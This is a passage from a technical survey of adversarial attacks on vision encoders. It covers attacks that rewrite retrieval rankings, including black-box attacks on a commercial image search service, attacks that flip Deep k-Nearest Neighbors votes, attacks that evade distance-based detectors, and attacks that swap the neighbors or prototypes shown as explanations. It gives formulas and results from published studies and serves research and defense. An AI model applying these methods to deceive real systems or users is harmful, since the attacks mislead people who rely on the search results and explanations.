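The attack's score is the mean average precision for the target class among the top 1,000 results. With 64-bit codes for ImageNet photographs, unaltered queries scored 2.0 and queries with random noise of the permitted size scored 2.1. Aiming at one image from the target class raised the score to 65.6, and aiming at the anchor raised it to 82.1. The failure of random noise fits the linear estimate, in which uncoordinated changes cancel out.

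Unaltered queries scored 70.1 for their own class, so the attack retrieved the wrong class more reliably than an ordinary photograph retrieved the right one. This is probably because the anchor is near the center of the target class, while many real photographs are near its edge. The method also worked on UCF-101, a collection of video clips of human actions, where the anchor attack scored 67.8 with 64-bit codes and the single-target attack scored 51.9.

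### Raising and lowering chosen items

Copying an embedding fixes the entire neighbor list, but an attacker may only want one item to appear or disappear. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, give the example of an online seller who alters a product photograph so that it ranks higher in image searches. They call this a candidate attack because it perturbs a stored item. A query attack perturbs the search image instead. For example, an advertising company might intercept the image on its way to the service and alter it.

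Both attacks start by writing the desired ranking as inequalities. For item c to rank above every other item x for query q, the distance d(q, c) must be smaller than d(q, x) for every x. As ranks are whole numbers and have no usable gradient, the attack penalizes each violated inequality by the amount of the violation:

loss = Σ_q Σ_x max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x))

The sums run over all the queries the attacker cares about and all the stored items. Each term resembles the triplet loss used in training, with the margin set to zero. Suppose item c is at distance 0.9 from the query and three other items are at 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1. The loss is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8. If a perturbation brings c to distance 0.5, the loss falls to 0.1 and c rises from third place to second. To lower an item's rank, the attacker reverses the signs inside the brackets. PGD minimizes the loss by changing the pixels of c in a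 candidate attack or the pixels of q in a query attack.

Moving the search image in a query attack also changes its distance to every other image, so a search for a lamp might return toasters. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second loss that keeps the query's other original top results near the top.

They tested the attacks on MNIST digits with a small convolutional encoder, which placed an image of the correct digit first for 99.1% of unaltered queries. The table gives the average rank of the chosen item as a percentage of the full list, where 0 is the top and 100 is the bottom. Each attack involved one query and one item.

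| Budget (pixel scale 0 to 1) | Candidate attack, raising | Candidate attack, lowering | Query attack, raising | Query attack, lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 44.6 | 3.4 | 45.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.03 | 33.4 | 6.3 | 35.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 93.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

Percentage ranks can mislead when the user sees only a few neighbors. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so a rank of 2.1% is about 210th place. Even with the largest budget, raising an item did not on average bring it close to the top five. Lowering an item through the query moved it only to 8.6%, but that is about 860th place, far outside any list a person would read. In these experiments, removing a neighbor was much easier than inserting one.

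Raising an item's rank was harder when the attack targeted several queries at once. With a budget of 0.3, an altered item reached an average rank of 2.1% for one query but only 17.9% for ten, because a single embedding cannot be close to ten scattered points. Lowering an item's rank worked almost as well for ten queries as for one (92.9% versus 93.9%).

Photographs were far more vulnerable than digits. In a longer follow-up, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a ResNet-18 encoder trained on bird photographs from the CUB-200-2011 dataset. With a budget of only 2/255, the attack lowered items from the top 1% of the ranking to an average rank of 99.6%, almost the bottom. A budget of 8/255 lowered MNIST digits only to 4.9%. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale clothing pictures, 8/255 lowered items to 12.7% and 77/255 to 95.0%.

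One possible reason is that an MNIST image has 784 values, far fewer than a color photograph, so there are fewer small effects to add up. The bird encoder was also less accurate on unaltered images (its first result was correct for 53.9% of queries) and had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size. Still, results on digits can greatly understate the danger for photographs. The same researchers developed training methods that make encoders less sensitive to these attacks.

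### Imposing a chosen order

The order of the neighbors can matter even when the set stays the same, as the rank-weighted vote in the fox example showed. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that perturbs the query so that a selected group of results appears in an order the attacker chooses.

A complete order of k items is equivalent to k(k − 1)/2 inequalities between pairs, or ten for five items. The Order Attack penalizes each violated inequality as before and adds a term that keeps the selected items near the top of the list. Some orders are geometrically impossible, in which case the attack satisfies as many inequalities as it can. For example, if three embeddings lie on a line in the order A, B, C, no query can have A as its nearest neighbor and C as its second, because any point closest to A is also closer to B than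 to C.

Zhou and colleagues measured partial success with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the desired order minus the share in the wrong order. For a randomly chosen target order, the unaltered query scores 0 on average. Using a ResNet-18 encoder, they tried to reorder the top five results for pictures from Stanford Online Products, a collection of retail photographs. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, τ rose to 0.40, so about 70% of pairs were in the desired order. Increasing the budget to 16/255 raised τ only to 0.48. For the top 25 results, τ reached at most 0.20.

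Much of the difficulty comes from the term that keeps the selected items visible. When the researchers removed it, τ rose to 0.93 for five products, but the products fell to an average rank of about 974, where no customer would see them. An attacker can therefore put a few items in almost any order if their position in the full list does not matter, but has much less control over the order within a short list.

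### One perturbation for many images

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that disrupts the neighbors of almost any image to which the attacker adds it. Li, Ji and colleagues brought this idea to image retrieval in 2019. As Tolias and colleagues describe it, the attack looks for one pattern that moves embeddings as far as possible from their original positions. In simplified form, it solves:

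maximize the average of ‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖₁ over many images x, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

The subscript 1 means the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the embedding's coordinates. Zhou and colleagues say the aim is to corrupt as many similarity relationships in the data as possible. The attacker needs gradients from the encoder, or from a sufficiently similar one, only while computing the pattern. Adding the pattern to a new image then takes one addition per pixel value.

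In the linear approximation, a single pattern can work for many images only if the embedding is sensitive to similar pixel changes in all of them. Using a single pattern gives the attacker less control, since the new neighbors depend on where each embedding lands. Zhou and colleagues also built universal versions of their candidate and query attacks, which target particular ranks, and report only a slight drop in performance.

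### Working from the returned list alone

An attacker usually has only black-box access to a commercial search service and cannot compute gradients. Someone attacking a classifier can check whether the confidence in the correct label falls, but a list of pictures without labels or scores provides no such signal.

*QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the list of retrieved results to guide the attack. It turns the similarity between the top k results for the altered image and the top k for the original into a loss. By submitting slightly different images and observing how this loss changes, the attacker can estimate which pixel changes reduce the overlap. The attack succeeds completely when none of the original results remain. Li and colleagues report a high success rate with few queries. A system that explains its labels by displaying neighbors therefore gives an attacker the information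 needed to replace those neighbors.

The Order Attack has a similar version for short lists. Each pair of selected items scores +1 if both appear in the desired order and −1 if the order is wrong or either item is missing. The attack tries to increase the average score over all pairs. Zhou and colleagues estimated gradients by random sampling. They searched over coarse patterns of 32 by 32 pixels to save queries, and the attack performed much worse without this reduction.

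The attack was tested on JD SnapShop, the Chinese online retailer JD.com's image search service, which returned the 50 most similar products and allowed each free user 500 queries a day. In the main demonstration, the search image showed a traditional Chinese garment, and the goal was to keep the first product in place and reverse the order of the next four. This took 200 queries and about 170 seconds, and no pixel value changed by more than 1/255. The similarity scores of the five products changed by at most 0.06.

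Typical results were weaker. With 100 queries per attack, a user could run five attacks a day. Over 204 attacks on the top five products, the average τ was 0.39, so about 70% of the pairs were in the desired order. Individual results ranged from complete success to −0.6, which is worse than not attacking. The average fell to 0.19 for the top ten products and 0.04 for the top 25. The attack could not reorder products with identical similarity scores, which were common for some searches. For one textbook, the results from 22nd to 50th place all had the same score.

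Larger perturbations made the order harder to control because they pushed the selected products out of the list. Zhou and colleagues observed this with random search, the simplest of their methods, in 50 attempts at each perturbation limit. At 2/255, nearly all of the selected products stayed among the 50 results. At 4/255 usually only one to three remained, at 8/255 at most one, and at 16/255 almost none. Someone who only wants to disrupt a neighbor list may therefore not need to estimate gradients.

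Crowding could explain why such crude changes succeed, even though random changes mostly cancel in the linear estimate. The catalog contains many near-duplicate photographs, so some swap distances are probably tiny, and even a small movement of the query can then reorder many products. However, JD's ranking method is secret and may use information other than image embeddings.

### When the attacker has only a substitute encoder

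Another way to attack a hidden encoder is to compute the perturbation on a different network and hope it transfers. The evidence suggests that a perturbation can spoil another network's output without producing the intended result. Sabour and colleagues found that, on average, 54% of the images they altered using one network were misclassified by other networks, but those networks usually did not assign them the guide's label. Tolias and colleagues' disguised queries lost most of their precision on VGG16 because matching a target in one embedding space does not match it in another.

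The Order Attack transferred even less. τ was between 0.27 and 0.41 on the network used to compute the perturbation, but between −0.02 and 0.02 on other networks, which is no better than chance. This was true even when the second network differed only in its random starting weights. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the different embedding spaces that the networks learn. They report that their earlier candidate and query attacks, which require less precise changes, did transfer to unknown networks.

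This matters more now than it did in 2021 because many systems use the same few public encoders. An attacker who correctly guesses that a service uses unmodified CLIP or DINOv2 can compute gradients on an exact copy instead of a substitute, but may still have to guess how the service resizes its images.

### Current encoders

Some systems estimate where a photograph was taken by retrieving similar pictures with known locations. *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (2026) perturbs photographs to prevent this, and examines the neighbors that two of these systems, Img2Loc and G3, retrieve before and after the perturbation. As published, Img2Loc searches CLIP embeddings.

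For unaltered photographs, the five nearest neighbors often showed the same landmark or place as the query. GeoShield, an earlier protective method, largely preserved this pattern. The new perturbation replaced the neighbors with pictures from visually distant parts of the embedding space, even with a budget of 2/255, and required no access to the internals of either system.

At least two modern retrieval systems therefore still have this weakness, at a budget as small as those that worked on ResNet-18. It is less clear how often such attacks succeed, because the comparison relies on example images and does not count replaced neighbors. It also tests whether an attack can drive neighbors away, which is easier than choosing new ones. The Img2Loc result does not establish whether DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3 has the same weakness, because their training differs from CLIP's and may arrange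 the embeddings differently. Testing only one attack can also mislead, since anyone who had tried only GeoShield, which failed, would have concluded that the neighbors were stable.

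## Attacks that flip the neighbor vote

To change the label a neighbor-voting classifier assigns, an attacker only needs stored cases of a wrong class to win the vote. Any cases of that class will do, so the attacker doesn't have to copy a particular image's embedding, though that can also work. The best-studied target is Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel designed partly as a defense against adversarial examples.

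### A vote across every layer

DkNN uses an ordinary trained network without changing its weights. It stores the activations of every training image at every layer. For a new input, it finds the k training images with the closest activations at each layer, measured by cosine distance, and pools their labels. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75, so a four-layer network yields 300 labeled neighbors.

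For each candidate label j, DkNN counts the neighbors that have some other label. This count is the nonconformity:

α(x, j) = number of neighbors, over all layers, whose label is not j

The raw count is hard to interpret, because some perfectly ordinary inputs have mixed neighbors. DkNN therefore compares it with the counts for a calibration set, a group of labeled images that played no part in training. The support for label j is:

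p(j) = share of calibration images whose nonconformity for their true label is at least α(x, j)

The prediction is the label with the largest p, and that p is its credibility. Its confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p.

For example, suppose 240 of an image's 300 neighbors are sixes and 60 are fives. The nonconformity is 60 for "six" and 240 for "five". If 75 of 750 calibration images have at least 60 disagreeing neighbors and none has 240, then p is 0.10 for "six" and 0 for "five". DkNN predicts "six" with a confidence of 1 but a credibility of only 0.10. Confidence is high because no other label is plausible, but credibility is low because the training data support "six" unusually weakly. Since p never rises as disagreement grows, the label with the most neighbors across all layers wins, apart from ties.

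### Claims to interpretability and robustness

Papernot and McDaniel argued that the neighbors explain a prediction in a form people easily understand. They demonstrated this with a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a ResNet classifier labeled "basketball". The ten nearest training images of that class showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbors showed white tennis players on grass. They concluded that both the ball and skin color had contributed to the original label.

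The argument for robustness is that a misclassified image still belongs to its correct class at the pixel level, so its representation must move to the wrong class somewhere between the first layer and the last. The neighbors at early layers should therefore disagree with those at later layers, which lowers the prediction's credibility.

Standard attacks on the underlying network still changed many of DkNN's labels. On photographs of traffic signs, the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, reduced the network's accuracy to 6.5% and DkNN's to 13.6%. The defense therefore depended mainly on recognizing bad predictions, and DkNN gave most of the attacked signs a credibility below 0.5.

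Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, single-guide feature matching, which alters an image so that its first-layer activations match those of the most similar image from another class. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of house numbers from the SVHN dataset at a budget of 0.1. They did not consider this a clear failure, because the successful images looked ambiguous to a person or had turned into the wrong digit. DkNN's robustness therefore depended on whether a better attack could flip the vote without changing the digit a person sees.

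### Replacing the hard threshold with a smooth one

Like the neighbor list, the vote gives an attacker no usable gradient, because a stored case gets one vote if it is closer to the query than η, the distance to the k-th neighbor, and none otherwise.

The attacker could instead minimize the squared distances to many wrong-class cases, because these distances vary smoothly. However, the farthest cases then influence the attack most, though they are the least likely to join the neighbor list. The attack also keeps reducing the distance to cases that already have a vote, which gains nothing.

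Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the abrupt threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They used σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4t)). Their attack on DkNN solves:

minimize over δ: Σᵢ Σ_λ wᵢ · σ( ‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(z + δ)‖ − η_λ )

The perturbation must stay within the budget, and the altered pixels must remain valid. The terms have the following meanings:

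- z is the original image and δ is the perturbation.
- xᵢ is one of the guides, which are the 75 training images of the target class closest to z at the first layer. The target class is the wrong class whose average is closest to z.
- f_λ gives the activations at layer λ, so the expression between the double bars is the distance from a guide to the altered image at that layer.
- η_λ is the voting threshold at that layer. Updating it would require a new neighbor search at every step, so the attack fixes it at the average distance from a training image to its k-th nearest neighbor.
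- wᵢ is +1 for a guide from the target class and −1 for any other guide. Here all the guides come from the target class, so every weight is +1.

Each term is close to 1 while a guide is too far away to vote and close to 0 once it is well inside the threshold. The sum therefore approximates the number of guide votes the attacker still lacks. If the threshold is 1.0, the slope of the curve is 1.0 for a guide at distance 1.0, about 0.42 at distance 1.5 and about 0.001 at distance 3.0. The attack thus concentrates on guides that are about to gain or lose a vote. (The minimum-norm attack described earlier refines this approach.)

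Sitawarin and Wagner compared the sigmoid attack with three simpler ones. The mean attack moves the image in a straight line toward the average of a wrong class until the label changes. The naive attack moves the image toward the average of a cluster of nearby wrong-class cases, 38 of them when k = 75. The single-guide attack, which Papernot and McDaniel had tried, requires the altered image to closely resemble one particular case, whereas the sigmoid attack can collect votes from whichever guides are easiest to reach.

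### Results on handwritten digits

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN with k = 75 and tested it on 9,250 MNIST digits. They assumed a white-box attacker who also knows the stored cases and the calibration set. In the table, distortion is the average Euclidean length of the successful perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack on DkNN | Accuracy left | Mean distortion | Mean credibility |
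|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | – | 0.664 |
| Mean attack | 13.13% | 4.408 | 0.017 |
| Single guide, 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 2.660 | 0.081 |
| Single guide, Euclidean length about 3.48 | 50.04% | 3.435 | 0.139 |
| Single guide, no fixed limit | 16.02% | 3.459 | 0.019 |
| Sigmoid, 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 3.476 | 0.104 |
| Sigmoid, Euclidean length about 3.48 | 0.59% | 3.375 | 0.376 |
| Sigmoid, no fixed limit | 0.00% | 2.164 | 0.048 |

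With a per-pixel budget of 0.2, the sigmoid attack reduced accuracy to 17.44%, while the earlier adaptive attack reduced it only to 88.91%. The sigmoid attack used more of the budget, but this does not explain the whole difference. When the sigmoid and single-guide attacks were allowed perturbations of about the same Euclidean length, accuracy was 0.59% under the sigmoid attack and 50.04% under the single-guide attack. When perturbation size was penalized but not capped, the sigmoid attack fooled DkNN on every digit with about half the distortion that the mean attack needed.

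A budget of 0.2 is large, equal to 51 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, but Sitawarin and Wagner found that these perturbations usually spread over the whole image without noticeably changing its meaning. This weakens the earlier suggestion that an attacker must turn the image into the wrong digit. The Euclidean attacks fit it better because they sometimes changed the digit itself, for example by thinning the stroke that distinguishes a six from a five.

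The same experiments included a plain neighbor vote on raw pixels, also with k = 75. Its accuracy on clean digits was 95.74%, lower than DkNN's, but it was much harder to attack. The sigmoid attack with a limit of 0.2 reduced its accuracy to 85.14%, and the version with no fixed limit needed an average distortion of 6.565 to reduce it to 9.89%. The naive attack, which the researchers tried only on this classifier, reduced it to 78.34%. The learned layers therefore seem to have made the vote more accurate but easier to attack. Part of the difference in robustness could come from the attack, since Sitawarin and Wagner suspect that a per-pixel limit poorly suits a classifier that uses Euclidean distance between pixels.

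### The cost of rejecting doubtful predictions

Credibility helps identify attacked digits. Successful attacks with a budget of 0.2 had a mean credibility of 0.104, compared with 0.664 for clean digits. Sitawarin and Wagner considered having DkNN reject every prediction with a credibility below 0.1. This would catch most attacked digits, but 28% would still pass at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. Accuracy on clean digits would fall from 98.83% to 91.15%, which is very low for MNIST.

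Because credibility is calibrated by ranking an input's support against that of ordinary images, a threshold of t can reject up to a fraction t of clean inputs. Raising the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs. The sigmoid attack with the larger Euclidean allowance reached a mean credibility of 0.376, so a threshold high enough to catch most of those digits could reject over a third of clean ones.

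These attacks were not designed to achieve high credibility. *AdvKnn* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) described an attack that imitates the mix of neighbor labels. It reached a mean credibility of 0.461 on MNIST with a distortion of 3.005. In one of the paper's tests, a threshold of 0.5 caught 71.42% of the attacked digits but rejected 47.54% of the clean ones, close to the expected maximum of 50%.

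### A wrong label with matching neighbors

When an attack flips the neighbor vote, the neighbors that serve as the explanation change along with the label. Sitawarin and Wagner show this with a handwritten six and its five nearest neighbors at each of four layers. Before the attack, all 20 neighbors are sixes. Afterwards, DkNN labels the image "five", and most of the neighbors are fives, including almost all of those at the last layer. Someone who checked the label against these neighbors would find that they agree.

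Mixed or irrelevant neighbors can warn a user that a prediction is unreliable, but an attack that makes the neighbors agree on the wrong label removes that warning. The user can still check the label against the query itself. This is easy when the query is a digit that looks like a six, but much harder when it is, for example, a medical scan that the user cannot confidently interpret without the neighbors.

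In the same illustration, the neighbors at the first layer generally remain sixes, so showing them to the user would reveal a conflict that is not visible at the last layer. This protection may be weak, because the sigmoid attack also targets the first layer and the credibility of attacked digits rises with the budget.

A display of neighbors can also hide disagreement without any attack. In the Obama example, Papernot and McDaniel showed only neighbors from the predicted class. Pictures chosen this way always match the predicted label, even if most of the actual nearest neighbors belong to other classes.

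### Beyond handwritten digits

DkNN's vote was also easy to flip on harder images. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the proportions of neighbor labels from a layer's activations. Because this network is differentiable, an attacker can run an ordinary gradient attack on it and then use the resulting image against DkNN itself. They used the attack settings from the original DkNN experiments, including budgets of 0.25 for MNIST and 0.05 for SVHN. DkNN's accuracy fell from 98.89% to 5.97% on MNIST, from 90.35% to 10.23% on SVHN and from 90.28% to 12.88% on Fashion-MNIST.

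The MNIST result is not directly comparable with the 17.44% above because the MNIST attack had a larger budget. On SVHN, the basic iterative method applied to the underlying network had already reduced DkNN's accuracy to 17.90%, so most of the drop in accuracy required no knowledge of the vote. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) also reports poor robustness for DkNN on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, and a trade-off between robustness and accuracy that worsens in deeper layers.

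*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) smooths the vote differently, giving each stored case a weight of e^(−d²/s²), where d is its distance from the altered input and s sets how quickly the weight falls. The attack adds up these weights across layers, then lowers the correct class's total relative to the target class's while penalizing the size of the perturbation. It therefore needs no preselected guides, and it moves the input away from correct-class neighbors as well as toward wrong-class ones.

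The direct evidence on DkNN dates from 2018 to 2021 and covers small images. More recent studies examine related detectors, which use distances in the embedding space to flag suspicious inputs instead of voting on a class. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 images so heavily that people could barely recognize them, while keeping the label intact. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from typical training examples while allowing for their spread, flagged all of these images. When the attack also penalized that distance, the detector flagged none, and at least 99% of the images kept their label. A detector fitted to separate data failed in the same way, so the attacker did not need the exact detector. A detector based on cosine distance to nearest neighbors flagged none of the images, even those made without this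 penalty.

Khan and Krawczyk tested neighbor distances with the modern encoder DINOv2 in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025). To find manufacturing defects, their system compares each patch of a photograph with stored patches from a few defect-free examples and treats a patch as suspicious if it is far from all of them. Like Li and colleagues, they trained a small network to imitate the neighbor search and attacked it with PGD. On a standard set of industrial photographs, the attack reversed the ranking with a budget of 8/255, so normal products tended to look more suspicious than defective ones.

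Their defense shifts the photograph by a few pixels several times, takes the median score for each patch, and uses another small network to move altered embeddings back toward normal ones. Khan and Krawczyk report that it restores much of the lost performance and withstands adaptive attacks. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) also reports that a nearest-neighbor detector of unfamiliar images strongly resists attack. Such results can depend heavily on the attack used. DkNN withstood its designers' adaptive attack on about 80% of MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3, but a year later the sigmoid attack reduced its accuracy to zero at the same budget.

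## Changing the neighbors while the prediction stays the same

An attacker can also replace the neighbors without changing the label. Anyone who monitors only the predictions will notice nothing unusual, but the user will see a different reason for the same answer. As far as Baniecki and Biecek know, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) presented the first adversarial attack on an explanation method.

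### The label-preserving objective

Suppose an image has k neighbors and the attacker would rather show k other stored cases. Let N be the set of present neighbors, T the set of chosen cases and y the current label. If z′ is the embedding of the altered image x + δ, the attacker solves:

minimize Σ_t Σ_b max(0, d(z′, t) − d(z′, b)) + λ · L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here t runs over T, b runs over N, and L is the classifier's error on the label y. The double sum shrinks as the embedding approaches the chosen cases and moves away from the present neighbors. Once all k chosen cases are closer than every present neighbor, none of the present neighbors can be among the nearest k. Some chosen cases may still be outside the nearest k, because other stored cases can be closer. The term with λ penalizes any movement toward another label.

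A penalty doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, so the attacker also checks the prediction at each step. In their attacks on maps of important pixels, Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps and, from the images that still had the original label, kept the one whose explanation had changed most. For a classifier that takes a vote among neighbors, the penalty needs a smooth substitute for the vote. Sitawarin and Wagner used a sigmoid count to flip labels, and an attacker could use the same count to preserve them. If every neighbor's vote counts equally, the label cannot change until the list of neighbors does, so a small movement may need no penalty.

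### Room for change under a neighbor vote

In the earlier fox example, coyote wins by three equal votes to two. The label stays the same as long as coyotes keep the lead, so the attacker can replace all three with other coyotes. The attacker can also replace the two foxes with coyotes, which makes a doubtful prediction look unanimous, or with wolves, which shows the user the wrong alternative.

An ImageNet class has roughly 1,300 training images, which can form about 30 trillion different sets of five. Some of these sets can't be the five nearest neighbors of any point in the embedding space, and changing an image's pixels may not produce others, but a vote among the neighbors would predict the same class for every set.

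The choice among same-class cases can matter in practice. Vadillo and colleagues point out that a wrong explanation from a medical system might lead to the wrong treatment even if the diagnosis is right. They also argue that a manipulated prototype explanation will convince people only if they can recognize the closest prototypes' key features in the input and, ideally, those features fit the predicted class. Cases from the predicted class meet the second condition automatically.

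### Movements that a linear layer ignores

With post-hoc lookup, the attacker may have much more freedom. A linear classification layer computes its class scores from the embedding z as Wz + c, where W is a table of weights with one row per class and c is a list of constants. If a movement v satisfies Wv = 0, then:

W(z + v) + c = Wz + c

Every class score stays the same, however long v is. The movements with this property form the null space of W. As *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) explains, the dimension of this space is the number of inputs minus the number of outputs when the rows of W are linearly independent, and larger when they are dependent. With 512 embedding dimensions and 10 classes, the null space has at least 502 dimensions. Predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the space of movements that leave the probabilities unchanged has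 at least 503 dimensions.

The neighbor search uses all 512 dimensions. In a toy embedding with two coordinates, suppose the search uses both but the classifier uses only the first. The query is at (1, 0), an insider is at (1, 0.5) and an outsider is at (1, −0.6). Moving the query just past (1, −0.05) puts it closer to the outsider, which then replaces the insider. The attacker could continue to (1, −100) and replace every neighbor without changing the classifier's scores.

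Confining the movement to the null space usually makes a swap more expensive. If P(a − b) is the part of the difference between outsider a and insider b that lies in the null space, the required distance becomes:

s₀(a, b) = s(a, b) · ‖a − b‖ / ‖P(a − b)‖

where s(a, b) is the ordinary swap distance. If half the length of a − b survives the projection, the query must move twice as far. If none survives, no movement in the null space can swap the pair. Two cases of the same class tend to have similar scores, so much of their difference probably lies in the null space, and swapping them should cost little extra.

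Scaling embeddings to length 1 does not remove the problem. If the layer has no bias terms, rescaling after a movement in the null space multiplies every score by the same positive factor, so the predicted class stays the same. The weighted lookup in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* does not remove the problem either. It compares the products of activations and class weights, and a movement in the null space can change these products while preserving their sum.

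More classes shrink the null space. With 1,000 classes and 512 dimensions, it can vanish. An attacker can still change the neighbors as long as the original class keeps the highest score, but unlimited movement of the embedding is no longer guaranteed.

The argument so far concerns movements of the embedding, but the attacker controls only pixels. In the linear approximation, a pixel change r moves the embedding by Jr and the scores by WJr. With ten classes, the attacker keeps the scores fixed by choosing an r that satisfies the ten equations WJr = 0. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, these equations have many solutions, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that any solution within the budget moves the embedding far enough to change its neighbors. Training might have left the encoder almost insensitive in those directions, so only experiments can show whether the attack works.

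Most existing work on null spaces addresses other questions. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) describes how Li and Short replaced the part of an image that a network's first layer ignores. The picture became unrecognizable, but the network classified it identically. Such a change cannot affect the neighbors, because every later layer, including the embedding, receives the same values. The attacker needs a change that alters the embedding but that the classification layer ignores.

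*Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) shows that an image's embedding can move far without a visible change to the image. In the paper's examples, however, the classification changed too.

### Training examples ranked by influence

Ghorbani and colleagues came closer to a direct test by attacking influence functions. Influence functions estimate how the error on one image would change if a particular training image had counted slightly more during training. They explain a prediction by showing the training images with the greatest influence.

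If the calculation covers only the weights of a two-class logistic layer, the influence of training image i is:

influence(i) = −(p − y)(pᵢ − yᵢ) · uᵀ H⁻¹ uᵢ

Here u and uᵢ are the embeddings of the query and the training image, p and pᵢ are their predicted probabilities, y and yᵢ are their labels (0 or 1), and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The last factor compares two embeddings, much as a neighbor search does. The ranking also depends on how poorly the classifier fits each training image, so an influential image is not necessarily a near neighbor.

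*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) compared the two methods by removing either the nearest neighbors or the most influential images and retraining the network. The effects on predictions were similar, though the paper suggests that using only a subset of the training data may have hidden differences.

For the attack, Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They retrained its last layer on 1,000 photographs to distinguish roses from sunflowers, and the network reached 97.5% validation accuracy. They calculated influence from that layer alone. They then changed every pixel value of a test image in a single step, by the maximum allowed amount, in the direction that lowered the combined influence of its three most influential training images.

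On 200 test images, an attack with a budget of 8 out of 255 left on average only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. The training images' influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated, although the attack targeted only three of those images. Random changes with a budget of about 10 left a rank correlation of 0.8. In one example, the network became more confident in its correct label of sunflower, while the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

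The single step has no penalty for changing the label, so it relies on the label staying the same. Ghorbani and colleagues offer a reason why it often should. They compared the pixel direction that changes influence fastest with the one that changes the prediction fastest, and concluded that the two can be perpendicular, in which case a short step along the first barely affects the prediction. Chance alone would produce perpendicular directions among so many pixel values, so the finding doesn't require any special separation between explanation and prediction. In the simplest network they analyze, a weighted sum followed by one nonlinear function, the directions coincide, so an attack on the explanation also disturbs the prediction.

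Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) later confirmed that influence rankings can be manipulated. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, they report efficient attacks on logistic regression models trained on ResNet embeddings.

### A handwritten 2 whose closest prototype is a 0

Among attacks that explicitly penalize changing the label, those on prototype networks provide the clearest evidence. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) attacks two networks that recognize handwritten digits. Both combine a short list of understandable quantities h(x), called concepts, with weights θ(x) that turn the concepts into class scores.

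The first network, SENN, has 12 concepts, which it illustrates with training examples. The attacker picks a target image x_t from another class and solves:

minimize ‖h(x*) − h(x_t)‖ + λ · L(x*, y)

The altered image x* should have the target's concepts but keep its original label y. In one example, an image of a 9 was altered to have concepts close to those of a 2. Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack across the test set, trying 100 random targets for each image. The attacked images typically came closer to an image of a different class than unaltered images are to the nearest image of their own class.

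In the second network, PrototypeDL, the concepts are the distances from the image's embedding to 15 learned prototypes, each of which the network can display as a digit. The attack uses two averages. D is the root-mean-square distance to the prototypes of the correct digit, and R is the same for all other prototypes. The attacker solves:

maximize D(x*, y) − λ · R(x*, y) − ξ · L(x*, y) − α · ‖h(x*)‖

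This moves the image away from its own digit's prototypes and toward those of other digits. ξ sets the penalty for risking a change in the predicted label. The α term penalizes large distances in general, which Zheng and colleagues found helped produce images that pass manual inspection.

They ran PGD with a budget of 0.3 per pixel and show five digits in detail:

| Digit and label | Closest prototype before | Closest prototype after | Distance to own digit after |
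|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (0.23) | 0 (0.94) | 1.12 |
| 3 | 3 (0.28) | 2 (0.58) | 0.73 |
| 8 | 8 (0.47) | 0 (0.76) | 0.91 |
| 5 | 5 (0.14) | 0 (0.51) | 0.78 |
| 7 | 7 (0.35) | 7 (0.95) | 0.95 |

The 2 kept its label even though prototypes of a 0, a 1 and a 9 were all closer to it than either prototype of a 2. The classification layer computes ten class scores as weighted sums of all 15 distances, so the distances can change in at least five independent directions without altering any score. The 7 is an exception because its closest prototype was still a 7, though a 1 was almost as close at 1.06.

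The attack did more to make the explanation ambiguous than to make it convincingly wrong. For the 2, D rose from 0.29 to 1.21 and R fell from 1.69 to 1.28, so its own prototypes ended up about as far away as the others. A careful user would also find a 0 an odd explanation for a 2. Across the test set, nearly all images were closest to their own digit's prototypes before the attack. Afterwards, the distances to the correct digit and to the closest wrong digit had almost the same distribution. Zheng and colleagues give no success rate, so the share of images with a wrong closest prototype is unknown.

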